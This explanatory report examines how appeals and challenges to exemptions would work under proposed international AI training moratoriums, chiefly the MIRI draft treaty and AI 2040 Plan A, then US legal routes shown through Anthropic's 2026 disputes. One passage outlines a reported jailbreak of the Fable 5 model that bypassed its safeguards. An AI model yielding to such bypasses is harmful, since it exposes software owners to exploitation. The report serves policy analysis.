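# Appeals and Challenges to Exemption Decisions under an International AI Training Moratorium

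## What is an exemption to an AI training moratorium, and who might contest a decision about one?

An international moratorium on AI training would be an agreement among states to temporarily forbid the large computations that produce the most capable AI models. No such moratorium is in force, but researchers have written treaty texts for one. An exemption, which some drafters call a carve-out, is permission for a training run that the moratorium would otherwise forbid. Anyone drafting the rules soon has to consider exemptions, because a ban on all large runs would stop a big medical model as well as an attempt at superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks).

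Someone has to decide which training runs are exempt, and others will dispute those decisions. A developer may think its request was wrongly refused, or a rival government may suspect that a model exempted as "medical" is really a general-purpose one. Such disputes are common wherever officials issue permits, but timing makes them harder to resolve for AI training. A run takes weeks or months and produces a file that anyone with access can copy, so a ruling made after the run ends may come too late to matter.

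### Training runs and how to limit them

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers use computers to adjust these numbers step by step until the model's outputs better match the data or do better under a scoring rule. A training run is one such process from start to finish. Pre-training comes first, uses very large datasets and gives the model its general abilities. Post-training then adapts the model, for instance into an assistant or a coding tool. Using the finished model to answer questions is not training, so a moratorium on training alone would not affect it.

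A treaty that bans large training runs needs a way to measure their size, usually the number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), that a run takes. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use this measure in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by what the finished model can do, but nobody can predict that with confidence before the run. A developer can count the planned operations in advance. The draft's counting rule prevents developers from lowering the total by switching to a different number format.

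Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24.

A moratorium could use measures other than FLOP. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed industry-wide limits that use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity is closer than FLOP to measuring what a model can do, but a developer applying for an exemption could only forecast it, so the first dispute would be about the forecast.

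### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues imagine a coalition led by the United States and China. Article IV of their text sorts training runs by size. Runs below 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, need no approval. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval, and member states must ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold.

To get approval for a training run, the state where it would take place first reports it to the agreement's Coalition Technical Body. The report includes all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China then check, at the facility, that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Both must agree in writing before training starts, and either may refuse or ask for changes. The Technical Body can monitor the run and request copies of the model during training.

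The draft sets a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which includes any further training of a model that predates the agreement. Many such models are already public, so no treaty could stop people from using them, but Scher and colleagues hope to prevent large modifications. The ban would therefore apply to a hospital group that wanted to adapt an older model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP of new training, even though the same amount of computation on a new model would only need approval.

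The ceiling is low by industry standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and they count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by mid-2025. About 30 had passed 10^25, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4, according to a footnote in MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement. So a company would need an exemption to repeat a training run that was ordinary in 2025. A ceiling this low would probably bring more applications, from a wider range of developers, than one set at the frontier.

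The ceiling also becomes less restrictive over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. If that trend continued, a run of 10^24 FLOP in two years would match one of 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. They propose restricting research on better algorithms partly for this reason, and they would let the Technical Body change the thresholds. An exemption for a run of fixed size with no expiry date would therefore permit a more capable model the longer the developer waited.

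### Why leave room for exemptions?

Article IV(4) of the draft lets the Technical Body authorise carve-outs for "safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology" and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. Members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can veto a carve-out. A carve-out may either permit a run above 10^24 FLOP under the Technical Body's oversight or create a presumption that the Technical Body will approve certain kinds of run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Only a run above 10^24 FLOP strictly needs an exception to the ban, but a run between the two thresholds also needs permission, and a developer who fails to get it is in much the same position as one denied an exception.

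Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement gives up some beneficial uses of AI, and exemptions reduce that loss. A model that steers a car or reads scans does not obviously bring anyone closer to superintelligence, and Article VIII, on research, permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation. There is presumably a political motive too, since a treaty that allowed none of these uses would win less support.

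Safety evaluation is on the list because blocking the experiments it requires would prolong the moratorium. One condition that Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting the restrictions is that the research field has a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). Some of that work requires training. For example, researchers may want to fine-tune a model to uncover hidden dangerous abilities, or build one with a known flaw to see whether their tests catch it.

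These categories describe a model's purpose, but the danger lies in what the model can do. A company could train a large language model on medical records and most of the internet, then call it medical technology, perhaps sincerely. The international body that grants or refuses exemptions would have to judge before the training run how general the model's abilities will be. Scher and colleagues say nobody can predict this with confidence, and they use FLOP to avoid having to, but the carve-outs make the prediction necessary again. Reasonable experts could disagree about the same application, which is the main reason to expect contests even where everyone acts in good faith.

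The draft has other gaps that lawyers could argue over. Article IV(4) sets no upper size limit for a carve-out and does not define a safety evaluation. It refers to the 10^24 ceiling but not to the separate limit on post-training, so it is unclear whether the hospital group in the example above could get a carve-out. Every run above 10^22 FLOP also needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Read literally, this includes runs with a carve-out, so one inspector could still stop them. Scher and colleagues present the text as an illustration and expect negotiators to add annexes, which would presumably close some of these gaps.

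A developer that was refused an exemption could not safely go ahead with the training and contest the refusal later. Under Article II, coalition members would assume that unauthorised AI development that exceeds the limits is aimed at superintelligence. The draft allows states to respond to attempts to build superintelligence with sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

### Appeals and challenges

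A decision can lead to an appeal or a challenge. An appeal is a request by the developer seeking the exemption to reconsider a refusal or a condition attached to an approval. A challenge is an attempt by anyone else to stop, narrow or reverse an exemption. In many systems, a sponsoring state would deal with the reviewing body on the developer's behalf, submitting the application and answering for the developer's conduct. The MIRI draft suggests this arrangement, since it makes states responsible for reporting training runs.

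| Who brings it | Kind of contest | Against whom | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, or its sponsoring state | Appeal | The reviewing body, or the developer's own government if it will not forward the application | Approval, or lighter conditions |
| Another state | Challenge | The reviewing body or the sponsoring state | An end to the run, a smaller run, or an inspection |
| A competing developer | Challenge | The reviewing body, directly or through a government | Reversal, or the same permission for itself |
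| A civil society group | Challenge | The reviewing body or the sponsoring state | Reversal, stricter conditions, or published reasons |

An appeal can correct a wrongful refusal, and a challenge can correct a wrongful grant. A wrongful refusal might delay a useful medical model by a year or prevent a safety experiment. Much of the disagreement about procedure comes from disagreement about risk. Anyone who shares MIRI's view of the danger will think a wrongful grant is far worse, possibly irreparable, and will want challenges to be easy and appeals hard. Someone who thinks the danger is remote, or who expects rivals to file challenges in bad faith, will want nearly the reverse.

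Applicants and challengers also start with very different information. The applicant knows its own code and data. Under the MIRI draft, the Technical Body's staff would also see them, under supervision, and the Technical Body would share information about declared runs with the United States and China. A third country, a competitor or a campaign group might know little more than that a run was planned, and might not know even that.

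### Standing, standard of review and suspensive effect

Lawyers use these three terms for the choices that determine how useful an appeal or challenge is. Suppose a company wants to train a drug-design model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the MIRI ceiling.

Standing is the legal right to bring a case. Suppose the company gets its exemption, and a competitor in another country believes the drug model is really a general-purpose model. If the treaty gives standing only to states, the competitor has to persuade its own government to act. That government may decline for reasons unrelated to the merits of the case, such as a trade negotiation it does not want to upset.

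The standard of review is how closely an appeal body re-examines the original decision. Suppose the reviewing body refuses the exemption because it expects the drug model to gain wider abilities. An appeal body that looks only for legal errors would check whether the officials applied the right threshold and gave the company a hearing, without reconsidering their forecast. An appeal body that can decide the matter afresh would have its own experts examine the code and data and make a new forecast. The company would prefer a fresh review, but it is less clear that this would produce better decisions, since the second group of experts would face the same uncertainty as the first.

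Suspensive effect is the rule that a contested decision does not take effect until the challenge is resolved. If the drug-design run takes three months and a challenge takes four, a treaty with suspensive effect keeps the chips idle for all four months, even if the challenge turns out to be baseless. Without it, the company has the finished model a month before the challenge is decided. The MIRI draft has a similar mechanism that lets the Technical Body order a pause when its monitoring finds worrying capabilities or behaviour, but an outside complaint would not be enough to cause one.

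### The situation in December 2026

No moratorium is in force, and Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist. Support for some kind of limit has grown a good deal since. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, and a coalition of civil society groups wants a global moratorium. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement that humans must always keep control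 of AI, which he will pursue through Britain's G20 presidency, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic supports a pause only if it is global, verifiable and includes China, Betz (2026) reported on 7 December in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, but he doubts that such a deal would last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026). The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, and the agreement that executives signed with President Trump in September relies mainly on self-regulation, The Brussels Times noted in *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase, Constantin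 (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Their plan is not a moratorium, but it would raise many of the same procedural questions, including who judges whether a developer's safeguards are good enough and where a developer that fails can appeal.

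## What do the existing AI treaty drafts say about appeals and challenges?

The MIRI draft offers no appeal to a developer that fails to get permission for a training run. Its articles on governance, training and disputes do not create an appeals board, require officials to give reasons, or set a deadline for reconsidering a refusal. States can complain about one another, but a complaint against the United States or China goes to a council where the accused government has a veto. Other proposals, such as *AI 2040: Plan A*, specify less. One objection to that plan, raised in July 2026, is that it settles disputes by bargaining and threats.

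### Who can block what in the MIRI draft

Under Article III, the Executive Council, made up of the United States and China, sets policy and adopts the budget. The Technical Body does the daily work under a Director-General, whom the Council appoints for four years and can recall. "Proactive" Council decisions need consensus. Each member can also veto any Technical Body decision on its own.

Scher and colleagues want these rules to reflect where power over AI lies, and they think a small Council can adapt the agreement faster. They also expect consensus to protect the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. These aims are sensible for setting a global threshold, but when the same rules are applied to a single training run, they create several vetoes that nobody can overrule.

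| Decision | Who can block it | What the losing side can do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The American inspector, the Chinese inspector, or the Technical Body if it cannot see enough of the data | Change the run or open the data, then ask again |
| A carve-out | The Director-General or either Council member | Nothing specific |
| A finding that a state broke the agreement | Either Council member | Nothing specific |
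| An emergency change to a threshold | Either Council member, after 30 days | Wait for the change to lapse |
| A protective action against a state | Nobody beforehand | Ask the Council to review it afterwards |

The inspectors represent their governments, so a refusal by the Chinese inspector is China's decision, not the Technical Body's. The American veto covers only the Technical Body's decisions, so the United States can use it to block an approval but not to overturn a Chinese refusal.

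Scher and colleagues seem to have expected few disputes of this kind. They point out that arms treaties often use numerical limits, which prevent arguments about the meaning of words, and 10^24 FLOP is such a limit. But no numerical limit governs the inspectors' discretion, and Article IV does not confine them to the list of approved techniques when they refuse. Carve-outs also depend on the Director-General's judgment.

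The Director-General may change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, and the change lasts 30 days unless the Council approves it for longer. If a company had planned a training run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP, the limit could drop below that overnight. The draft leaves unclear whether a run already in progress would have to stop.

The one route open to private parties is Article VIII, which allows researchers and organisations to ask the Technical Body's Research Controls division to clarify or change the boundaries of restricted research. Every member state has a representative in that division. A company could use this route to argue that its method should not count as restricted, but not to get a particular training run approved. Either Council member could veto a change in the rules.

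### An American medical model

Suppose a company in Boston wants to train a model that reads CT scans and drafts reports for doctors. The run would take 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is under the ceiling, so the company needs approval but not a carve-out. The US government reports the run and opens the code and data to the Technical Body, which does not object. The American inspector signs, but the Chinese inspector does not, because the training data contains a lot of ordinary text. The company included the text so the reports would read well, but the inspector suspects the result would be a general-purpose language model.

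The two sides might agree on less text or a smaller run, and most disagreements would probably end this way if both governments wanted the system to work. But the inspector is not required to explain a refusal or say what change would be enough.

If the talks fail, the company cannot use the dispute procedure in Article XI, which is open only to states, so the US government would have to take up the case. It would notify China and copy in the Director-General and the Council. China would then have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to clarify its position. Scher and colleagues modelled this article on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for a clarification. They halved the time because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even five days may be too long.

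China would therefore answer Washington within a week, but it might reply only that Article IV lets either inspector withhold approval and that its inspector did so. The text supports that reply. Washington could accuse China of using its discretion in bad faith, but Article IV contains no standard for judging that accusation.

The United States could next ask the Council to help resolve the matter. The Council can have the Technical Body compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. This might help, since the Technical Body's experts have seen the code and could tell China that its inspector had misread it. But China is one of the Council's two members, and the Council has no deadline. Even if China came to agree with the United States about the complaint, Article XI would provide no suitable remedy. The measures it lists are extra monitoring or restrictions,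 the surrender of AI hardware, sanctions, and a recommendation that states take protective actions. These might deter a state from training too much, but they would not get the Boston company its approval. The two governments could agree to let the run go ahead, but they don't need Article XI to do that.

### A Chinese exemption that Washington disputes

Suppose a Chinese carmaker asks for a carve-out to train a driving model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The United States, like any other Council member, could veto the carve-out at the start, and nobody could override it. The draft does not require a member to give reasons for a veto and sets no deadline for one, so the carmaker could not be sure when its permission had become final.

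A late challenge is harder. Suppose the United States lets the carve-out through, and two months into the run its intelligence agencies conclude that the carmaker is training a general-purpose model. The United States complains, and China replies within five days that the run matches the application. The United States then asks the Council for an inspection and a finding that China has broken the agreement, but both require China's consent.

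The draft does not require a Council member to recuse itself when it is accused of a violation. A lawyer might argue that a finding of violation is not a "proactive" decision and so does not need consensus, but the draft contains no other voting rule.

In a Council of two, barring the accused member from voting would make the accuser the only judge, and neither government is likely to accept that. The draft allows the Council to grow, but under consensus every new member adds another veto. A larger Council would help only if the voting rule changed as well.

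The United States would have a few other options. It could try to veto the carve-out retroactively, arguing that its veto never expired. The Technical Body could order a pause, though China would presumably try to veto it. Article XII also mentions an appeal to the UN Security Council, where China has a veto too.

The next step is protective action under Article XII. A state with credible evidence that another is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement may sabotage the project through cyber operations, seize chips or attack a data centre. Except in an emergency, it should first try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. It needs nobody's permission, but it must publish what it is targeting and when it will stop. The Council reviews afterwards whether the action was necessary and proportionate. Washington would be the accused in that review, and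 it could block a finding against itself as Beijing had done.

The carve-out would give Beijing some protection, because only unauthorised projects are presumed to be aimed at superintelligence. Washington would therefore need evidence that the carmaker had gone beyond its authorisation or was using it to hide work on superintelligence. But Washington would judge that evidence itself, at least until the review. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can stop a state from taking measures it considers necessary for its own security. They hope that Article XI works quickly enough for governments to wait for a ruling, but there may never be one in a dispute between the Council's two members.

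Article I gives the purpose of the dispute procedure as "to minimize unnecessary Protective Actions". The same words appear in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A five-day time limit and a closed technical session can serve that purpose even without a binding decision, by helping to keep two nuclear powers from attacking each other's data centres over a misunderstanding, but they are much less useful to a company that thinks an inspector made a mistake.

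The lack of an appeals process may simply be a gap for a later annex to fill. In their notes on amendments, Scher and colleagues warn that overzealous actors could impose misguided restrictions for little or no benefit. They propose careful review of major changes to the agreement, but that review would not cover a decision about one hospital model.

### States without a seat on the Council

Other countries are in a weaker position. Brazil, for example, could complain under Article XI about a carve-out for China, but could not veto it. If Washington and Beijing agreed that Brazil itself had broken the rules, Brazil could not block the finding, and the Council could require it to give up AI hardware. The Council may invite selected states to join its debates and see sensitive information, but those states cannot vote.

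A Brazilian company with a refused application would also have less leverage than the one in Boston, because its government has no inspector who could hold up Chinese runs in return. Brazil could recommend an amendment, which the Council would have to consider but could reject. It could also raise the matter at a review conference, the first of which would be held three years after the agreement began. Brazil could withdraw, but a government is unlikely to do that over one training run, because withdrawal requires a year's notice and the removal or disabling of all its large chip clusters.

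The procedure can therefore produce binding findings against every state except the United States and China, the two that matter most for frontier AI. That exception may be unavoidable in any deal both countries would sign. But it means that exemptions for American and Chinese developers, probably the most dangerous ones to get wrong, would depend on each government's willingness to use its veto early.

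### The argument over Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the *AI 2027* forecast. It is a recommendation written as a story, not a legal text. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI progress so that superintelligence arrives around 2040 instead of 2030. Plan A allows a good deal of training, so developers would not be seeking exemptions from a general ban. Governments would still have to decide which kinds of training to allow, and they would sometimes disagree.

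The plan relies on the United States and China each being able to see what the other is doing. The goal, according to *Introducing Plan A*, is for the American government to be able to audit sites holding at least 98.5% of China's chips, and for China to be able to do the same in the United States. Frontier developers must also publish their research. The plan is backed by the threat of what *Introducing Plan A* calls mutually assured compute destruction, meaning that each country can destroy the other's AI computing capacity if it is willing to lose its own.

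The blogger 1a3orn called the plan half a deal in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, because it describes in detail how governments would watch the chips but has almost nothing on how they would agree about what the chips may do. The main evidence is a passage of the scenario set in 2031. A Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model pick up new skills on the job and could have huge economic value. But safety assessments in the scenario depend on studying a model before release, and they would mean little if the model kept changing afterwards. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, while American regulators and outside risk assessors want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain, threaten and yell, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too. More generally, practices end up banned everywhere once "a majority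 of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" consider them unsafe.

According to 1a3orn, an agreement is supposed to produce different results than raw power would without it, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is meant to do. Governments would also hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy if arguing were their only recourse in a disagreement that could end with the destruction of their chips. And there is little reason to expect the more powerful government to be the one that is right about continual learning.

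One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better system if someone proposed one. The author thought even the "relatively structureless" version, in which research is public and governments improvise case by case, would be a significant improvement on the present.

1a3orn answered that the lack of structure would itself keep governments from signing. With nuclear weapons, 1a3orn added, radar stations can detect a missile launch and both sides know it, whereas evidence that an AI project had become dangerous would be more like the verdict of a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing. A challenge to an exemption has the same weakness, since it may also depend on a forecast that experts dispute.

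Friedman also objects, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, that verification does not help if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable. Chinese leaders might fully understand the risks and still prefer a less capable AI industry that they control. In that case, a Chinese refusal to accept an American ruling on a training run would not be due to missing information.

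The Plan A author is right about the comparison with the present, when a company can run such an experiment without telling any foreign government. But 1a3orn asked whether Washington and Beijing would sign this deal and keep to it, and the reply does little to answer that. It also seems unfair to single out Plan A. The MIRI draft has more clauses, but a serious dispute between the United States and China under it also ends with the two governments bargaining.

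The MIRI draft adds a rule for what happens while a dispute is unresolved. If the new continual-learning method were not on the list of approved techniques, no training run above 10^22 FLOP could use it, and either government could veto adding it to the list. The presidents might still argue, but the large runs would not take place in the meantime, whereas the passage from Plan A does not settle whether the Chinese company must stop. That difference is a strong reason to prefer the MIRI text for anyone who most fears a wrongly granted exemption. However, the same rule would let one government keep the Boston company's scan reader on hold for as long as it liked.

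Plan A is more open than the MIRI draft. Under Plan A, companies and nonprofits around the world notice the Chinese result and argue about it in public before the presidents get involved. Under the MIRI draft, outsiders would not normally see the details of a declared run or the technical sessions on a dispute. Neither plan gives a scientist in a third country a formal right to challenge a training run, but under Plan A the scientist would at least know what there was to object to.

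1a3orn doubts that the missing procedure would be easy to write, because any rule that suited the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China, and vice versa. If other countries had votes, China would worry that democracies would hold a majority. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by never letting a Council member be outvoted, but this means the Council can deadlock.

### Proposals built on audits

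Proposals for treaties that limit computing power go back at least to 2023, when Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a global cap. A later proposal, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), would allow development above a compute threshold but require audits of the model and of the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI Safety Institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

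Under such a treaty, a developer would not need an exemption but would have to avoid a pause. A developer would therefore appeal against an order to stop work already under way, with staff and chips idle, while a challenger would complain that the institutes had failed to issue such an order. A network also raises the question of whose view prevails if the British institute is satisfied with a model and the American one is not. The proposal discusses five processes that would support a treaty: building scientific consensus, standardisation, auditing, verification and incentives. Dispute settlement is not among them, although auditing would surely lead to disputes.

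Audits are also central to the most recent of these proposals. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit. An independent audit would help in the Chinese carmaker's case, where the dispute is about whether the company is training the model it described. It would help less in the Boston company's case, because inspectors can already see the data and code and the disagreement is about what the model will turn into.

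Actual diplomacy is at a much earlier stage. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Scher and colleagues outline six stages for reaching their proposed agreement. Stage two includes secure communication channels and advance notice of major training runs, and negotiations on a training ban begin in stage three.

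## What can a developer do if its own government refuses permission?

States would carry out a moratorium through their own ministries and regulators, so a developer's first refusal might come from its own government. In the MIRI draft, the US government has to report the Boston company's scan reader before any inspector looks at it, and the draft gives the company no way to make it do so. The company would have to rely on national law. In the United States it could ask officials to reconsider, negotiate with them or sue. Anthropic did all three in 2026, in two disputes with the US government. Neither dispute was about training, but they are the best evidence so far of how long each route takes and how closely American judges examine decisions that officials justify on national security grounds.

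### The June 2026 shutdown

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit frontier models for government review before release. Ten days later his administration restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic had already released.

The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about one in Anthropic's Fable 5. Amazon competes with Anthropic but also invests in it and supplies it with computing power. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

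On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before providing two of its models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone.

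The two sides described the jailbreak very differently. Anthropic said it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said it made a cyber weapon operable. A later account in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* falls between the two, reporting that in one case the model demonstrated how someone could abuse a flaw. The government published no findings, so outsiders can't easily judge whether an appeal would have deserved to succeed.

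Anthropic chose to negotiate. White House officials first wanted a guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. On 26 June the Commerce Department let roughly 100 vetted American companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos 5. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day, DW reported. In return Anthropic agreed to look for security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman.

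Negotiation took 18 days, while Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon, described below, took far longer to reach judgment. But Anthropic had to make promises about future models to settle a complaint about one jailbreak. A tribunal that could only uphold or cancel the letter would have had no power to demand those promises.

A developer that agrees to a government's request before any formal refusal may have no decision to appeal. Lau and colleagues note that in June, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the White House's request. A government could discourage a training run with a similar request.

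### A customer goes to court

One of Anthropic's customers filed the first lawsuit over the June order. Legion LegalTech, a legal-software company with developers in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports. The company said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, on which it had built its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

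Legion argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The department had relied on a rule about exports that might help foreign military intelligence and on its authority to set interim controls on emerging technologies. The military intelligence rule names particular countries, including China and Russia, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it against every foreign person. The department had advised industry three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat sending Fable a prompt as a release of technology, because the user never sees the model's parameters or source code. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but he too doubted that remote use counts as an export.

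Legion dropped its case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's own law firm, Spencer Fane. No judge ruled on the Commerce Department's disputed authority, so the department could send a similar letter on the same basis. Short refusals will often escape review this way, because the government can relent before a judge rules.

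### How an exporter appeals to the Commerce Department

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that certain exports now need a licence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier sent such letters to Nvidia about products bound for China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). These letters take effect without public consultation. According to S&P Global, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the same process.

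Kessler's office also hears the appeals. The rules, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, let anyone "directly and adversely affected" by a BIS decision ask the Under Secretary to reconsider it. They exclude some decisions, such as a refusal to remove a company from the Entity List, the department's blacklist of foreign parties. They do not exclude licence refusals or "is informed" letters. An appeal has four steps:

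1. The company sends a written appeal, which must arrive within 45 days of the date on the notice. For the letter of 12 June, the deadline was 27 July.
2. The appeal explains how the decision harms the company and why the Under Secretary should change it. The company may ask for an informal hearing when it files, but the Under Secretary can say no.
3. At a hearing, the company argues from documents already in the file. The courts' rules of evidence do not apply. If another official runs the hearing, that official sends the Under Secretary a summary and a recommendation.
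4. The Under Secretary decides "within a reasonable time" and gives written reasons. The decision is final.

The standard of review is formally generous, because the Under Secretary can consider any information, consult anyone and reach a fresh judgment on the facts. But the Under Secretary also runs the bureau that made the decision, and may hand the appeal to another of its officials. Had Anthropic appealed in June, it would have been asking Kessler to overturn a letter signed by his boss.

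The restriction also stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary agrees to suspend it. If a company had booked chips for a three-month training run, an appeal with no fixed deadline could easily outlast the booking. The main thing the company could count on is a written explanation at the end, which Anthropic did not get on 12 June.

### How much is left for a court to review?

American companies can usually challenge a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside decisions that are arbitrary or lack evidence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 rules out such challenges to most export decisions. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts these decisions from the usual procedures and judicial review.

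Judges can still stop an agency that acts *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers, but this is very hard to prove. The leading example is *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*. The Commerce Department put Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, on the Entity List in 2020 for using forced labour. The company denied the charge and sued. Judge Katsas (2022) wrote that such a claim can succeed only if Congress has not expressly barred this kind of review and the company has no other procedure for its claim. The agency must also have plainly violated a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute, so an ordinary misreading of the law is not enough.

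The court would not consider whether the evidence supported the accusation of forced labour, and it doubted that it could enforce the department's own regulations. It also gave the government extra deference because the case involved national security and foreign affairs. Katsas called the claim "a Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate attempt with little chance of success. Changji lost in July 2022, two years after the listing, and that ruling decided only whether to grant a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. Moloney (2025) likewise criticises Entity List decisions for long delays, poor transparency and limited judicial review.

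By this test, Legion could have lost even if it was right that access is not an export. Its best argument may have been that Congress must clearly authorise a power this large, a doctrine central to the Supreme Court's decision in February against the administration's tariffs, but it is unclear whether that would have been enough. Constitutional claims are another possibility, since the Changji ruling dealt only with the statute and regulations.

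If Congress put training permits under the 2018 Act, or copied its clause on judicial review, a developer would have very little chance of overturning a refusal based on a bad forecast, because the judge would not examine the forecast. That clause might matter more to a developer than any of the treaty's provisions on appeals.

### The two rulings on Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's other dispute did produce rulings, but they conflicted. Early in 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. Anthropic sued in March. It also brought a narrower case in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., because the Pentagon had made parallel designations under different laws.

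In the first case, a preliminary injunction stopped the sanctions from taking effect, according to EFF, a civil liberties group that supported Anthropic in court. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on 27 August. Lin wrote that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" and had no "articulable basis" for believing that the company would sabotage its models (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). She found that neither the Constitution nor the statute allowed such penalties for criticism.

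In the second case, Anthropic filed a brief on 22 April (Anthropic, 2026). A divided panel ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). The majority held that national security concerns justified excluding Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

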